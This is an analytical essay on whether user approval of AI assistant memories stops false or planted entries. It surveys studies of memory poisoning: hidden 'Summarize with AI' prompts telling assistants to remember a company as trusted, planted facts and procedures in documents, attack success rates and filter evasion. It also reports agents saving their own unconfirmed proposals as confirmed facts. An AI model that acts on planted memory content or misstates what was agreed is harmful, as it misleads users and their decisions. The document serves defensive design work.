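*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports another simulation, of ten-task sessions in which people become readier to approve with every prompt they answer. The policies ranked differently depending on how strong this fatigue was assumed to be. The researchers conclude only that fewer prompts help if those that remain are "the ones that matter". In the memory example, an assistant with 42 candidates could ask about 21 picked at random and save the rest silently. That would leave the user about four and a half minutes better off than saving all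 42 silently, but the assistant would still store about two bad entries without showing them to anyone.

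## Whether approval stops false and planted memories

The calculations above used one catch rate for every bad candidate, but the rate must depend on the candidate's content and source. People can reject a false statement about their own diet without looking anything up, but they have much less basis for judging a supplier's payment terms that an assistant proposes to remember from an email.

### What the user can judge

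The best reason to ask users to approve a memory entry is that they know whether they were joking, got a date wrong or meant a relative's diet. Checking the entry against the conversation can't reveal this.

The prompt has to make the error visible, though. It could present a memory from the gluten remark in several ways.

| What the prompt shows | What the user can notice |
|---|---|
| "Save 1 new memory?" | Nothing about the content |
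| "Remember your dietary needs?" | The topic, which is right |
| "Remember that you are gluten intolerant?" | The invented condition, if they read to the end |
| "Remember that you avoid gluten?" | Very little, because it is true today |
| "Remember in all future chats, with no end date, that you avoid gluten? You wrote: 'I'm avoiding gluten for two weeks for a test.'" | The missing end date |

The user can truthfully answer yes to the fourth prompt because the entry is true today. It becomes false only when the test ends, and by then the user is no longer being asked. For the user to see the problem in advance, the prompt has to show the exact entry, how long it will last, where it will apply and the words it came from. It should also show whether the user said it or the assistant inferred it.

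### Wording that is nearly right

The change from "I'm avoiding gluten" to "User avoids gluten" is common. In *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of statements that differed only in verb form, such as "I am working at Corvida" and "I work at Corvida". The first suggests that the job may be temporary. In 210 of 381 pairs, the three main models wrote "works" for the first statement and kept the second unchanged. The reverse never happened. Mem0 lost the hint in 49 of 128 such statements, and when the user had added "for now", it dropped those words in 91 of 128. The researchers wrote these statements for the test. With real statements from existing collections of conversations, each of the three models lost the hint in roughly a fifth to a third of cases.

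The effect depends on which model later uses the note. GLM-5.2 acted without checking with the user on 64% of the "works" notes and 40% of the "is working" notes. Gemini 3 Flash showed a smaller gap, another model showed the opposite pattern, and others showed no difference.

A user who works at Corvida has no reason to reject the entry "User works at Corvida". Storing the user's own words is a better remedy, and it works whether or not anyone approves the entry. In an exploratory test, the difference was preserved for later models in records that kept those words but lost in free-text notes. One person whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed about memory and privacy wanted something similar, with users editing memory themselves and "no need for the LLM to refine".

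Saved notes can also sound more certain than the user did. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a user state a claim or strong opinion to an agent, then asked related questions in a new chat. In 38.8% of runs, the saved note presented the claim with more authority than the user had. In one example, a user insists that discarding belongings is never right and asks for a method of keeping everything. The agent saves this as a preference. When the user later asks for a decluttering guide for a client, the agent writes one instructing the client to catalogue every item.

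This user would probably have approved the note, because it describes what they asked for. Approval can show that the user agrees with an entry, but not that the entry is true or should apply in someone else's house.

Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it, compared with 35.6% of runs where it hadn't. The agents chose what to save, so the saved claims may have been the more persuasive ones. But when the researchers firmly instructed one model, MiniMax-M3, not to save the claim, its failure rate fell to the level of runs that saved nothing, which suggests that saving the claim caused many of the failures. Editing the note afterwards worked better than correcting the agent in chat, but it lowered the failure rate by only about six points, from 36.3% to 30.3% in one agent.

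### Judgments of character and facts about a project

A judgment of character is harder to check than a date or an address. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of AI companions, one participant described an AI that treated them as introverted in every situation, although they were sometimes outgoing. Another often confided in the AI and objected when it concluded from this that they wanted a listener more than guidance. Both recognised the mistake once the AI acted on it. If an approval prompt had shown the first participant "User is introverted", it might have seemed accurate.

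Harmless-looking notes can also change answers. Cahyono included ordinary earlier chats, such as one about organising a garage, in which the user never mentioned anxiety. After such a chat, a Gemini model left out decision-critical information 27% of the time, compared with 16% when memory held only the facts of the scenario. A user reviewing those notes might have found no reason to reject them.

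A person who approves a fact about shared work may not know whether it is right. A new member of a team can't easily judge "The billing service must stay on the old database". People also misremember who contributed what. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), when a participant and an AI had split the work, with one supplying the idea and the other elaborating it, participants later misattributed the elaboration about one time in five. So a developer who reviews "Team decided to use SQLite" a month later may not remember whether the team decided it or the assistant suggested it.

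Agents also confuse proposals with confirmed facts when they write memories. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) reports an audit of what two agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, stored after conversations that contained the agents' own proposals. When the agents stored proposals that the user had never acknowledged, 86–100% of the entries presented them as confirmed information or facts about the user. An approval prompt would at least let the user confirm or reject the proposal while the discussion is still fresh.

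### Do people correct what an assistant assumes?

*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) offers limited evidence. Eight people each held 30 conversations with an assistant that could use its memory in half of them. Two annotators marked every reply that stated, asked about or assumed one of eight personal attributes, such as age or occupation, and how the person reacted. With memory on, there were 214 such mentions, of which participants corrected 5%, confirmed 11%, declined to discuss 4% and did not address 80%.

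The 5% doesn't measure how often people catch mistakes, because the researchers didn't record the participants' true details, and many of the uncorrected mentions may have been right. They had also told participants not to state these attributes, so correcting a mistake could mean breaking the instructions. And a passing assumption in a reply is easier to ignore than a question that needs an answer.

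In the pilot researchers' larger simulation, where language models played the users, the software's summaries recorded details that the assistant had introduced and the user had not corrected, despite an instruction to record only what the user said. A memory system that treats silence as approval will store the assistant's guesses in the same way. Odin AI avoids this by rejecting a candidate memory if nobody responds.

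The closest comparison of reviewed and unreviewed memory is in *VerificAgent* (Nguyen, Desai and colleagues, 2025). An agent that operates Microsoft Office built up notes while practising, and experts then corrected or removed bad ones. On PowerPoint tasks, OpenAI's computer-use model succeeded 25% of the time with no memory, 47.2% with unreviewed memory and about 52% with reviewed memory. There were only 36 tasks, so review added about two successes, which could be chance.

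Review was quick, though, when a tool highlighted suspicious phrases. Experienced reviewers checked 50 entries in about seven minutes with the tool, or about eight seconds each, compared with more than a minute each without it. Eight seconds is well below the half-minute per prompt assumed in the earlier calculation.

These reviewers judged claims about software that anyone can test, such as whether a keyboard shortcut works, not notes about themselves. Xu and colleagues studied users and the memories saved about them, but compared blocking chosen topics with managing entries afterwards. None of these studies compared the number of false entries between a group that approved its memories and a group whose memories were saved automatically. The argument that approval reduces false memories about users therefore relies on people's knowledge of themselves and on evidence from other kinds of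 prompt.

### How outside content becomes a trusted note

When an assistant summarises a web page, the model receives the page's text and the user's messages as one sequence, with no reliable boundary between what the user asked for and what the page contains. If a sentence on the page reads like a request to remember something, or like a useful fact, the model may save it. The saved note often has no record of its origin. In the next conversation, the software loads it alongside the user's real preferences, and the model gives it the same weight.

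Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a different team from the one that studied ChatGPT logs, describe four routes into an agent's memory:

- The agent follows an explicit instruction to save something.
- The agent applies a standing rule to save whatever seems relevant.
- The agent condenses a conversation that has grown too long or has ended.
- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure, called a skill.

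Only the first needs anything that looks like a command.

Most attempts to mislead a model through a web page work only when the model reads that page, but a planted memory has to be saved only once. The entry will still load in later chats, even if the page is deleted and the user closes the original chat. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, point out that a check on any single conversation can't cover both the write and its later effect.

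Lin and colleagues warn that if a process rewrites a planted claim as a general lesson, the lesson may be loaded more often and seem more authoritative than the original. They also describe an experiment in which removing an agent's harmful skills restored little of its performance, because the agent had already built newer skills on them. Removing the newer skills as well helped more, but some of the damage remained.

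### Microsoft's report on companies that plant memories

In February 2026 Microsoft reported that ordinary businesses were trying to plant memories in AI assistants. Its security researchers reviewed 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic and found over 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The companies had hidden the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with the prompt already filled in. The prompt combined a request for a summary with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, or something similar.

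Every case involved a real company, and one was a security vendor. Several prompts promoted health or financial sites, where a biased recommendation could do serious harm. Freely available tools create the buttons and are marketed as a way to gain a presence in "AI memory".

These numbers are counts of attempts, and Microsoft gives no figures for how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry or how many recommendations changed. It demonstrated a successful write with a made-up website, and its account of a finance chief who chooses the wrong cloud supplier is hypothetical. It also says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported earlier. Microsoft sells products that search for such links, so it had a commercial interest in publicising them. Still, the wording of the prompts leaves little doubt about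 what the companies wanted.

### How often planted entries take hold

Dash, Ge and colleagues measured the effect in 3,240 controlled test cases for two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. In each case, a user gave the agent an ordinary task, such as reading a document or dealing with email, using material that contained planted content. A second model checked whether the content had reached the agent's memory. If it had, the researchers opened a new session, asked a related question and checked whether the planted entry influenced the response.

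| Planted content | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: influenced a later session, if saved | Hermes: saved | Hermes: influenced a later session, if saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction to remember | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Instruction that takes effect when the user says yes to something else | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Claim repeated so that it survives summarising | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
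| Statement that looks like an ordinary fact | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| False record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| Harmful step in a reusable procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58% | 62% |
| Average | 34% | 17% | 67% | 65% |

An attack must pass both stages to have any effect. Multiplying the two rates in each row and averaging the results gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Hermes saves more freely and loads its stored memory into every new session, while OpenClaw uses an entry only if the agent searches for it.

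Many planted entries look like ordinary facts. An entry might describe a step as the company's normal procedure, or record that a task went well when done a certain way. Such entries contain no commands, and the agent saves them because they look worth saving. The best of four automatic filters flagged 84% of the more obvious attacks but only 42.5% of these entries.

The rates come from deliberate attacks on two agents with their default memory settings, so they don't show how often users encounter planted content. Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, and results might differ with another. For email, chat and web tasks, the researchers supplied the outside material as a labelled block of text, whereas a real agent would have fetched it. No user approved or refused anything in these tests, so they measure the problem without showing whether approval would solve it.

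### The argument for approval, premise by premise

Someone who believes that approval solves this problem is relying on five premises:

1. The software shows the user every candidate memory before it takes effect.
2. The text on the screen is faithful to what the assistant will store and use.
3. The user can tell from that text when a memory is unwanted.
4. The user is paying attention.
5. Nothing else writes to memory.

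If all five premises hold, no unwanted memory takes effect. If they hold only some of the time, the failures add up. For example, if each premise holds for 90% of the bad memories for which the earlier premises held, approval would stop about 59% of all bad memories (0.9⁵).

The first premise is the easiest to guarantee, because ordinary software can hold a write until someone clicks a button. It fails if the model decides whether the user has agreed. In the tests, instructions that took effect on an unrelated "yes" usually got into both agents' memory. A "yes" typed in the chat may answer a different question, so the approval has to be a separate control tied to one entry. Lin and colleagues similarly define an authorised write as one that has a verified source and has been checked against the rules in force at the time. A system can't meet this definition by marking its own entry as approved.

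The second premise fails when background synthesis rewrites an approved entry, as in the gluten example. It can also fail when the approval prompt shows the model's description of a memory instead of the stored text. That description can mislead the user, especially if outside content has influenced it.

How well the third premise holds depends on the planted entry. Approval should work well on Microsoft's examples. A user who asked for a summary of a page about pensions, and gets a request to remember the site as a trusted source on finance, has good reason to refuse. Nguyen and colleagues tested similarly blunt cases by giving their Office agent 60 malicious instructions, such as one about deleting old files without permission. Thirteen got past two automatic filters, and human reviewers removed all 13. With so few cases, the reviewers' true miss rate could be as high as about 20%, and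 checking for errors was part of their job.

A false memory is much harder to notice when it resembles a routine fact. A user who asks an agent to read the company's travel policy expects it to remember what the policy says, so if one line of the document is false, the resulting memory fits both the document and the task. A longtime employee might recognize the error, but a new one would have to look up the correct rule, which few people will do before answering an approval pop-up.

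The evidence on the fourth premise is discouraging. Few of Anthropic's testers refused the planted dangerous command. In *Ghost of the past*, Zhang and colleagues found that 36 of 40 people had never noticed the private information in their stored memories. Planted memories also arrive at a bad moment, when people have clicked a summary button to save time.

Even a perfect approval prompt can't stop claims from being stored by routes that bypass it, so the fifth premise may be the hardest to guarantee. The agents that Mao and colleagues tested kept claims in user profiles, general memory and skills, so a prompt attached to only one of these leaves the others unprotected. Lin and colleagues describe agents that passed goals to later agents through shared files, even with their memory feature disabled. Where background synthesis reads old chats, a user can decline an entry and still find the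 same claim in a later summary.

A refusal can also affect what a system infers about a user. In Kaneko and colleagues' simulation, users who lacked health insurance declined to discuss it more often than others. After a refusal, the system's next guess moved towards "uninsured", which was right for some users and wrong for others. A background process that can read "User declined to save: gluten intolerant" might likewise treat the refusal as a hint about the user's health. Designers can prevent this by not letting the process read refused memories.

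### What a shown source repairs

Defenders of approval can reply that users would catch more false or planted memories if the prompt also showed each memory's source. Showing the source works well for the invented gluten intolerance, but how much it helps with other memories varies.

| Candidate memory | Source beside it | What the source reveals |
|---|---|---|
| "This site is a trusted source on finance" | A request that a link on the site filled in | The user didn't write the request |
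| "Hotels over the limit need no approval" | An email from outside the company | An outsider made the claim; it may or may not be true |
| "User works at Corvida" | "I am working at Corvida" | The job may be temporary |

In the first row, the company's link puts its request in the box where users type, so a simple record would list the user as the source. That would make the planted memory look more trustworthy than one from a web page. The software would need to record that a link supplied the text.

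A source may also be incomplete. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) distinguishes unsupported memories from valid ones whose cited passages contain only part of their support. The researchers do this by searching the earlier conversation for more passages and checking the memory again. An incomplete citation could lead a careful user to refuse a good memory, but it could also hide an error. If the user mentioned the two-week test on Monday and said "I'm avoiding gluten" on Tuesday, a prompt that quotes only Tuesday's message will seem to fully support "User avoids gluten".

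Showing the source in the approval prompt doesn't help if the user doesn't read it, and it doesn't stop memories that are saved another way. But if the software stores the source with the entry, the user can still check it later. When the assistant suggests rice flour in the spring, the user can open the entry, see the sentence about the two-week test and delete the entry, even if they approved it without reading.

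## Asking only when it matters

An assistant that asks about every candidate memory takes up the user's attention with notes such as "Prefers short answers", but one that never asks can save "User is gluten intolerant" without the user seeing it. Some products fall between the two. Microsoft's Copilot asks about information that seems important, Claude leaves out sensitive topics unless the user turns them on, and Odin AI lets customers turn on automatic approval for high-confidence candidates. Each needs a routing rule to determine which candidates the software handles itself and which it asks the user about.

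### Four ways to sort candidates

Software can sort candidate memories by source, saving what the user said and applying stricter rules to text from documents, web pages and tools. This requires a separate record of how each piece of text arrived, because text can misstate its own origin. Sorting by source fails when text moves from one channel to another. A "Summarize with AI" link puts a company's words in the user's message box, people paste emails into chats, and an agent's summary of a web page can look like the agent's own note. Sorting by source also misses most mistakes about the user. For example, the gluten remark came from the user, but the assistant introduced the error afterwards.

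Under a sensitivity rule, the software asks before saving entries about subjects such as health, money and religion, and saves the rest automatically. If the model fails to recognise one of these subjects, the software saves the entry without asking. Entries that are harmless alone can also be revealing together. For example, three gluten-free recipes and a specialist's phone number suggest a diagnosis. Many damaging entries aren't sensitive, such as "Use SQLite" in a project that runs on SQL Server.

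Sorting memories by effect separates a note about tone from one that changes what an agent buys, sends or deletes. Ding and colleagues classify stored items in a similar way, as evidence, preferences, policies, skills or commitments that the agent can carry out. But when an entry is written, nobody knows how later conversations will use it. Ding and colleagues point out that a stored preference can silently set the details of a tool call. "Prefers window seats" only affects conversation until the agent can book flights, and then it may cost the user money. An entry's grammar is also an unreliable guide to its effect. "Hotels over the limit need no approval" looks like a fact, but an agent that files expenses would act on it.

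Under a confidence rule, the assistant saves what the model is sure of and asks the user about the rest. This works only if the scores match how often the model is right and measure the right thing. Odin AI's score of 0.85 for the product launch entry may have been right about what the user said, but it did not reflect that the entry would soon be out of date. *Jarvis* has its model score whether the user openly said something lasting, which is closer to what matters. Neither kind of score helps much against planted text, because a web page can state a false claim plainly.

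The rules fail on different candidates, so software can apply all four and follow the strictest result. The user then gets more prompts, and some bad candidates will still be saved. If the rules flag 80% of the bad candidates and the user rejects half of those, the system stops 40% of all bad candidates.

### Waiting for more evidence

Software can also put off the decision. *Not Yet in the Profile* (Kim, Shah and Wang, 2026) describes a system that keeps a short profile of each user and a separate buffer of interpretations still in doubt. The model that makes predictions about the user receives the profile but never the buffer. Whenever new behaviour comes in, a second model, the manager, reads both and decides whether to change the profile. It also writes rules for each user about how much evidence is enough.

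In one of their examples, a fantasy fan gives a fantasy drawing guide three stars out of five. The reader may be tiring of fantasy, or may rate drawing guides lower. The reader later gives five stars to a fantasy novel and three to another drawing guide, which suggests the second explanation. A system that had already recorded "losing interest in fantasy" would have made worse predictions in the meantime. In the researchers' book data, 6.3% of all ratings were low ratings for a genre the user usually rated highly. Users rated the same genre four stars or more within the next ten interactions after 64% of these low ratings, compared with 78% of high ratings. A low rating is therefore weak evidence of a change in taste.

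They tested the system on public records of book ratings, film tags and questions posted to community sites.

| | Average error in book ratings, in stars | Correct film tags | Score for answers, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the buffer | 0.580 | 53.1% | 0.416 |
| Without the buffer | 0.590 | 48.6% | 0.390 |
| Best competing method with a profile of the same size | 0.594 | 50.6% | 0.402 |
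| With the buffer, just after ambiguous behaviour | 0.687 | 49.7% | 0.423 |
| Without the buffer, just after ambiguous behaviour | 0.719 | 46.2% | 0.366 |

The overall gain on book ratings is a hundredth of a star, and the version without the buffer did slightly better on a measure that penalises large errors more heavily. The researchers trained only one manager for each version, so chance in training may explain some of the smaller differences. On two of the three tasks, the buffer helped more after ambiguous behaviour, where it should help if the idea is right. No users took part, and a star rating is a different kind of evidence from a remark in a chat.

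Across the three tasks, the manager put 1,540 uncertain interpretations into the buffer, and between 64% and 79% of them, depending on the task, were still there at the end. The manager moved only 39 directly into the profile. It used the buffered interpretations mainly as supporting evidence, citing them in 581 changes to the profile. Kim and colleagues note that longer histories may need a way to clear out old entries, and that the buffer should follow the same access and deletion rules as the profile because it contains unverified guesses about people.

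Waiting works only if later evidence can distinguish between the possibilities. Someone avoiding gluten for a two-week test will ask for gluten-free recipes during those weeks, just as someone on a lasting gluten-free diet would, so the software would have to wait for a conversation after the test. It also shouldn't count repetition as confirmation when a claim comes from an outside source, since a company can put the same claim on ten web pages.

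### Expiry, batches and undo

An expiry date limits how long a false entry can do harm. Suppose a false entry would waste 20 minutes of the user's time, spread evenly over a year. If the software deletes it after 30 days, it wastes less than two minutes, and a half-minute prompt is no longer worthwhile. But a true entry deleted that early loses the same share of its value, so a short expiry date suits facts that are only true for a while, such as the gluten test. This requires the system to keep the date, and in Panthi and colleagues' test, Mem0 often dropped even the words "for now". Software should never let a nut allergy expire silently, because the missing entry could do more harm than a stale one.

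Reviewing candidate memories in batches reduces the time lost to interruptions. Suppose each prompt takes 30 seconds: 22 for the interruption and eight for reading, which is how long Nguyen and colleagues' reviewers took per entry with their tool. Someone who sends 20 messages a day and gets one candidate per 11 messages would see about 13 a week. Separate prompts would take six and a half minutes a week, and a single weekly review about two. In the earlier worked example, this lowers the catch rate at which asking beats silent saving from 30% to about 13%.

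A weekly list also puts "User is gluten intolerant" next to "User shops at gluten-free bakeries", so a reviewer can spot that the second came from the first. But the assistant can't use proposed entries while they wait for review, and by the weekend the user may have forgotten the remark behind an entry, so the list has to show it. If the software saves entries first and lists them later, the list only notifies the user, and a false entry can do harm for up to seven days before the user sees it.

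Undo can repair answers well if someone finds the bad entry. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) planted entries in agents' memories, deleted them, and asked the same questions again. Between 90% and 96% of the answers that had followed a planted entry became correct, depending on the type of attack. But the researchers knew which entry to delete, and the agents hadn't yet built other memories on it. Undo also can't reverse a payment or unsend an email, so it works better for entries that affect answers than for those that affect actions.

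### Automatic filters and what they block

Software can also check candidate memories without involving the user. Gao and colleagues compared a range of such filters on 1,227 hand-checked cases and ten language models. In each case, an agent received misleading content from a user's message, a tool or another agent, and was later given a task where acting on that content could do damage. Some attacks used a single false entry. Others split the claim across several entries, each harmless alone, or planted an entry that mattered only in a particular situation, such as an instruction to copy an outsider on the month-end report.

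The table gives the share of answers that matched what the attacker wanted, and accuracy on the same tasks when nobody had planted anything.

| Filter | All attacks | Single entry | Split across entries | Triggered later | Accuracy without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Rank memories from tools and other agents lower | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
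| Reject conflicts with trusted memories | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| A language model judges each candidate | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
| Source ranking, conflict check and a check for unusual entries | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

A filter that checks candidates one at a time can't detect that three harmless entries will later combine into a false claim, or predict which future task will trigger an instruction. Ranking entries by source does little by itself, because it makes the software less likely to load a planted entry but leaves the entry in the store.

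The conflict check is simple enough to follow by hand. It compares a candidate with each trusted memory and computes

r = min(1, 0.45a + 0.35s + 0.20u)

Here a measures the overlap in wording, s indicates a mismatch in details such as email or web addresses, and u indicates words such as "update" or "replace". The filter rejects the candidate if r exceeds 0.58 for any trusted memory. A candidate with no overlap scores at most 0.55, so the filter always admits it. For example, it would admit "User is gluten intolerant" when the trusted memory is "Eats everything", because the two have no words in common. But an honest request to replace an old email address triggers both s and u, so an overlap of only 0.07 is enough to reject it.

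The last column of the table understates the filters' drawbacks because it doesn't measure how many legitimate updates they block. In those runs, the information needed for the task was already in memory, and several of the filters admit such material without checking it. In a separate test, the necessary fact arrived as a legitimate update. A control that rejected every write blocked all the attacks, but only 2.2% of its answers were right. The researchers also tuned the adjustable filters to keep about 85% of legitimate memories. If a good memory is worth two minutes, losing 15% of them wastes 0.27 minutes per candidate in the worked example, about half as much as a prompt does.

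*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four filters on 750 turns of ordinary conversation with no attacks and asked 255 questions about the content, running everything three times. A search for suspicious phrases blocked nothing. A model that screened each turn before the system extracted memories blocked 9 of 2,250 turns and added 1.5% to the tokens used. Another model that screened memories as the system retrieved them added 3.0%. All four filters together added 4.5%.

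None of the filters caused a detectable loss of accuracy, though with so few questions the test could have missed a loss of one or two points. The previous version of the study had attributed a 4.4-point loss to the retrieval filter. Bhowmik traced about two-thirds of that loss to the use of a different model to answer the questions in the filtered runs.

However, the retrieval filter made many mistakes that did not show up in the accuracy results. It withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of the questions, and an audit of 50 of its decisions found 48 unjustified. In 26 of them the memory was relevant to the question, but only three turned a right answer into a wrong one. The filter saw each memory without the question or the original remark.

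The fourth filter in Bhowmik's test rejected anything that didn't come from the user, which is the strictest way to handle web pages and documents. The test conversations don't record where text came from, so the filter treated everything as the user's and never rejected anything. The test therefore didn't measure how much useful information the filter would block. It would stop a planted instruction, but also the opening hours that the user wanted the assistant to note from a restaurant's website.

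### Limiting what a memory can do

Filters check an entry's content, which an attacker can reword. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes that the system set each entry's permissions when it writes the entry, based on where the entry came from. Entries from the user or a trusted tool can support an action such as a payment. The agent's own notes can inform its answers. Entries from outside content can't justify any action.

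These limits also apply to whatever the agent derives from an entry. Louck gives the example of a web page containing an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up. The agent summarises the page in its own words, and weeks later a user asks about backups. Under this scheme, the summary has the same limits as the page, so the agent can't send the list because of the summary. A trusted tool's output also counts as outside content if the agent gave the tool outside content.

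When the agent proposes an action, the software checks the detail that matters, such as who will receive a payment:

1. If no outside content led the agent to that recipient, the payment goes ahead.
2. If outside content did, the software looks for trusted sources that confirm the recipient. Two are enough if they are independent, such as the company's supplier register and the bank. Two services from one vendor count once, and repeated web pages don't count.
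3. Without two such sources, the software asks the user to authorise this particular payment. The authorisation covers one recipient and one amount, and works once.

In tests with eight models, attacks on an unprotected agent succeeded 84% of the time when the agent received the planted text directly and 68% when the text arrived reworded or repeated. A filter that judged content stopped the direct attacks but none of the reworded or repeated ones. Louck's scheme stopped both kinds and still allowed every legitimate action that had two confirmations. In another test, removing the two-source route still blocked the attacks but cut task completion from 96% to 77%.

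The tests gave the software correct labels for where each entry came from, and with those labels the perfect score follows almost directly from the design. When an attacker controlled two independent trusted sources, 67% of attacks succeeded. Requiring three sources stopped these attacks, but then the software has to ask the user whenever only two are available. Louck doesn't know how often even two exist in practice.

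Facts about a person may have only one source. No register can confirm that someone prefers aisle seats, so the scheme falls back on asking the user. "Pay this shop £40?" is a better question than "Trust this shop?" because it is more concrete and comes when something is at stake, but the user still has to read it. The scheme also doesn't protect ordinary answers, so a planted entry can still change what the assistant recommends.

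### A decision table

The next table applies the earlier comparison of a prompt's benefits and drawbacks to each kind of candidate. It assumes, as before, that a prompt takes half a minute and that users refuse 5% of good candidates. The other figures are illustrative. The fifth column gives the share of bad candidates that users must catch for asking to be better than both saving silently and saving nothing.

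| Candidate | Chance it is bad | Harm if bad | Value if good | Catch rate needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style preference the user stated: "Prefers short answers" | 5% | 5 min | 2 min | Asking never wins | Save |
| Everyday fact the user stated: "Owns an underwater camera" | 5% | 20 min | 2 min | 60% | Save with notice |
| Guess from one request: "Likes Nirvana" | 40% | 5 min | 2 min | 68% | Hold |
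| Sensitive fact the user stated: "Has coeliac disease" | 5% | 100 min | 20 min | 29% | Ask |
| Sensitive guess: "Is gluten intolerant" | 40% | 100 min | 20 min | 73% | Don't save |
| User's instruction that changes actions: "Always pay for express delivery" | 5% | 500 min | 20 min | 30% | Ask |
| Outside claim that could change actions: "Hotels over the limit need no approval" | 10% | 500 min | 20 min | 67% | Hold with its source; ask before acting |
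| Outside request to remember something: "This is a trusted shop" | 90% | 100 min | 2 min | Asking never wins | Refuse |

A wrong style preference does so little harm that asking users to approve it would take more time than it saves, even if they caught every error. For everyday facts, a notice is better than an approval prompt. If one user in five acts on the notice, users would have to catch about 80% of errors when prompted for asking to be the better choice.

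Guesses from one request are often wrong, so saving them silently does more harm than good. Asking would help only if users caught at least 68% of the errors, and most would rather not answer questions about Nirvana. The assistant can hold the guess without bothering them, and a second request may confirm or rule it out.

A sensitive fact that the user stated is valuable. For example, every recipe for someone with coeliac disease has to take the condition into account. Asking before saving such a fact is better than saving it silently if users catch at least 29% of the errors, which seems likely when the prompt shows the diagnosis beside their own words. If they caught fewer, saving silently would be slightly better when measured in minutes, but the GDPR's requirement of explicit consent to the use of health data would still be a reason to ask. If the software only guessed the sensitive fact,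 users would have to catch nearly three-quarters of the errors for asking to be worthwhile, and holding the guess would still leave an unconfirmed diagnosis on file. The software should drop the guess and propose saving what the user actually said.

Either of the two kinds of entry that change actions could waste a working day for the user, but users can easily judge only one of them. They know whether they want express delivery every time, but they may not know the company's hotel rules, so asking about those rules when the entry is written would mostly annoy them. The assistant can store the claimed rule with its source and mention it in answers, as Louck's scheme allows, then ask when an expense claim depends on it. Requests from outside content to remember something are so rarely in the user's interest that the few good ones don't justify a prompt.

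These decisions depend on the estimates. If testing showed that only 10% of an assistant's guesses from one request were wrong, saving each one silently would bring a net gain of 1.3 minutes, and holding it back would lose that gain.

### Two notes, from remark to decision

The earlier remark "I'm avoiding gluten for two weeks for a test" comes from the user, so the source rule would let it through, but it concerns health. The candidate "User is gluten intolerant" is a sensitive guess, so the software drops it. The user did mention avoiding gluten for a test, so the assistant asks, "Remember until 16 March that you are avoiding gluten for a test?" If the user ignores the question, the software saves nothing. If the user agrees, the software deletes the entry on 16 March, so the assistant won't avoid wheat flour in the birthday cake recipe in the spring.

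The assistant doesn't need to ask someone who has already allowed it to remember health topics. If the entry expires after two weeks, a mistake can do harm only for that long, so the software can save the entry and show a notice with its wording and end date.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of a page about coffee grinders, and the page contains a line telling assistants to remember its shop as trusted. The software refuses to save this because the instruction came from the page. If the instruction came from a "Summarize with AI" link instead, the software can refuse it only if it has recorded that the link was the source.

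The agent might instead write a note of its own, such as "This shop is reliable for coffee equipment". Under Louck's scheme the note has the same limits as the page, so it can't trigger a payment to the shop without confirmation. It could still move the shop to the top of a list of recommendations, since the scheme doesn't cover answers. A biased recommendation is most of the harm a claim like this can do, so the software shouldn't save the note. If the user buys a grinder there, likes it and tells the assistant to remember the shop, the candidate comes from the user, so the software can save it with a notice.
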